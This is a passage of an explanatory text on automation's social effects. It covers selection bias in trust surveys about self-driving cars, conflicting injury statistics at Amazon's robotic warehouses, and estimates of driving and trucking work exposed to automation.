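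Companies hope that riding in a self-driving car will lead people to trust the cars. Comparing riders with non-riders can't show whether it does, because people who already trust the cars are more likely to ride. Suppose 130 of 1,000 people trust them, and half of those 130 have taken a ride, along with 5 percent of the others. About 60 percent of riders will trust the cars, compared with 7 percent of non-riders, even if no ride changed anyone's opinion. Researchers could measure the effect by offering free rides to a random half of a group and surveying everyone before and after.

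Surveys of public trust can help a company decide how to introduce a service, for example by showing which fears it should address with published data. The level of trust isn't evidence of how safe the cars are.

### Injuries in automated warehouses

A robot can injure workers without touching them if it changes the pace of their job. Gordon Burtch, Brad Greenwood and Kiron Ravindran studied more than 140 Amazon warehouses, some with robots and some without. According to George Mason University's *Warehouse automation hasn't made workers safer* (2025), severe injuries, which cause people to miss work, were 40 percent lower in the warehouses with robots. Non-severe injuries, such as sprains and repetitive strain, were 77 percent higher. This increase was especially large during busy periods such as Prime Day and the winter holidays.

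The robots had taken over heavy lifting and long walks, which probably explains the drop in severe injuries. But the remaining work was faster and more repetitive. The researchers also analysed thousands of online posts by Amazon workers. Workers in robotic warehouses described the job as less exhausting, but some reported having to pick items two to three times as fast.

Earlier figures appear to contradict the fall in severe injuries. The news organisation Reveal found injury rates 50 percent higher at Amazon warehouses with robots, according to Tech Brew's *Injury rates were reportedly 50% higher at Amazon's robotic warehouses* (2020), though Amazon disputed Reveal's definition of a serious injury. OnLabor reports that a union coalition put the serious injury rate in robotic warehouses at 7.9 per 100 workers in 2019, more than 54 percent above the rate in Amazon's other warehouses.

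Different definitions of a serious injury may account for much of this conflict. The US Senate HELP Committee, which covers health and labour, counts an injury as serious if the worker needs time off or modified duty. Burtch and colleagues class many injuries that lead only to lighter duties as non-severe. Suppose a traditional warehouse has three severe and four non-severe injuries per 100 workers. By their percentages, a robotic warehouse would have 1.8 severe and 7.1 non-severe injuries, so the combined rate would be 27 percent higher even though severe injuries would be less common. The combined rate would rise by the union coalition's 54 percent only if traditional warehouses had about four non-severe injuries for every severe one, so definitions may not explain the whole gap. The warehouses may also differ in size, age and the goods they handle.

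Amazon's most common warehouse robots carry shelves to workers along a marked floor, which doesn't require machine learning, so the study is evidence about automation in general. It is mainly useful for deciding how to introduce robots, since a manager can keep the machines while lowering workers' targets and rotating their tasks.

But managers may not want to give up the extra output. According to the Senate HELP Committee, Amazon's leaders redirected an internal project called Soteria from reducing injuries to maximising productivity without increasing injuries. The committee found no evidence that Amazon had adopted the project's later proposals for reducing injuries. Amazon disputes the committee's account. If the committee is right, this was closer to a deliberate trade-off than to the gradual drift that Vaughan described.

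### Driving jobs

Driverless vehicles could eliminate driving jobs altogether, but the number affected so far is small. Waymo's vehicles cover nearly four million miles a week, about as much as 4,000 full-time drivers would if each drove 1,000 miles. The number of jobs displaced is probably lower, because some passengers would otherwise have walked or taken a bus.

*Impact of automation on long haul trucking operator-hours in the United States* (2022), by Aniruddh Mohan and Parth Vaishnav, estimates how much of drivers' work would be affected if automated trucks took over the highway stretches and people drove only the urban ends. Automation would affect about 10 percent of drivers' long-haul hours if the trucks could operate only in the southern states, where most companies were testing them, and could affect up to 94 percent if they could operate in all weather. Additional short-distance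 work was unlikely to make up for the lost hours. These figures, based on freight data from 2017, show how much work is exposed to automation, but they don't predict how many people will lose their jobs or when.

The operating domain thus affects jobs as well as safety. Job losses don't make a truck more dangerous, so they are a separate consideration in deciding whether to allow it, and a matter for legislatures more than for safety engineers. Expanding the domain in steps would give drivers more time to find other work, and the difficulty of proving a low death rate is already a reason to expand it that way.
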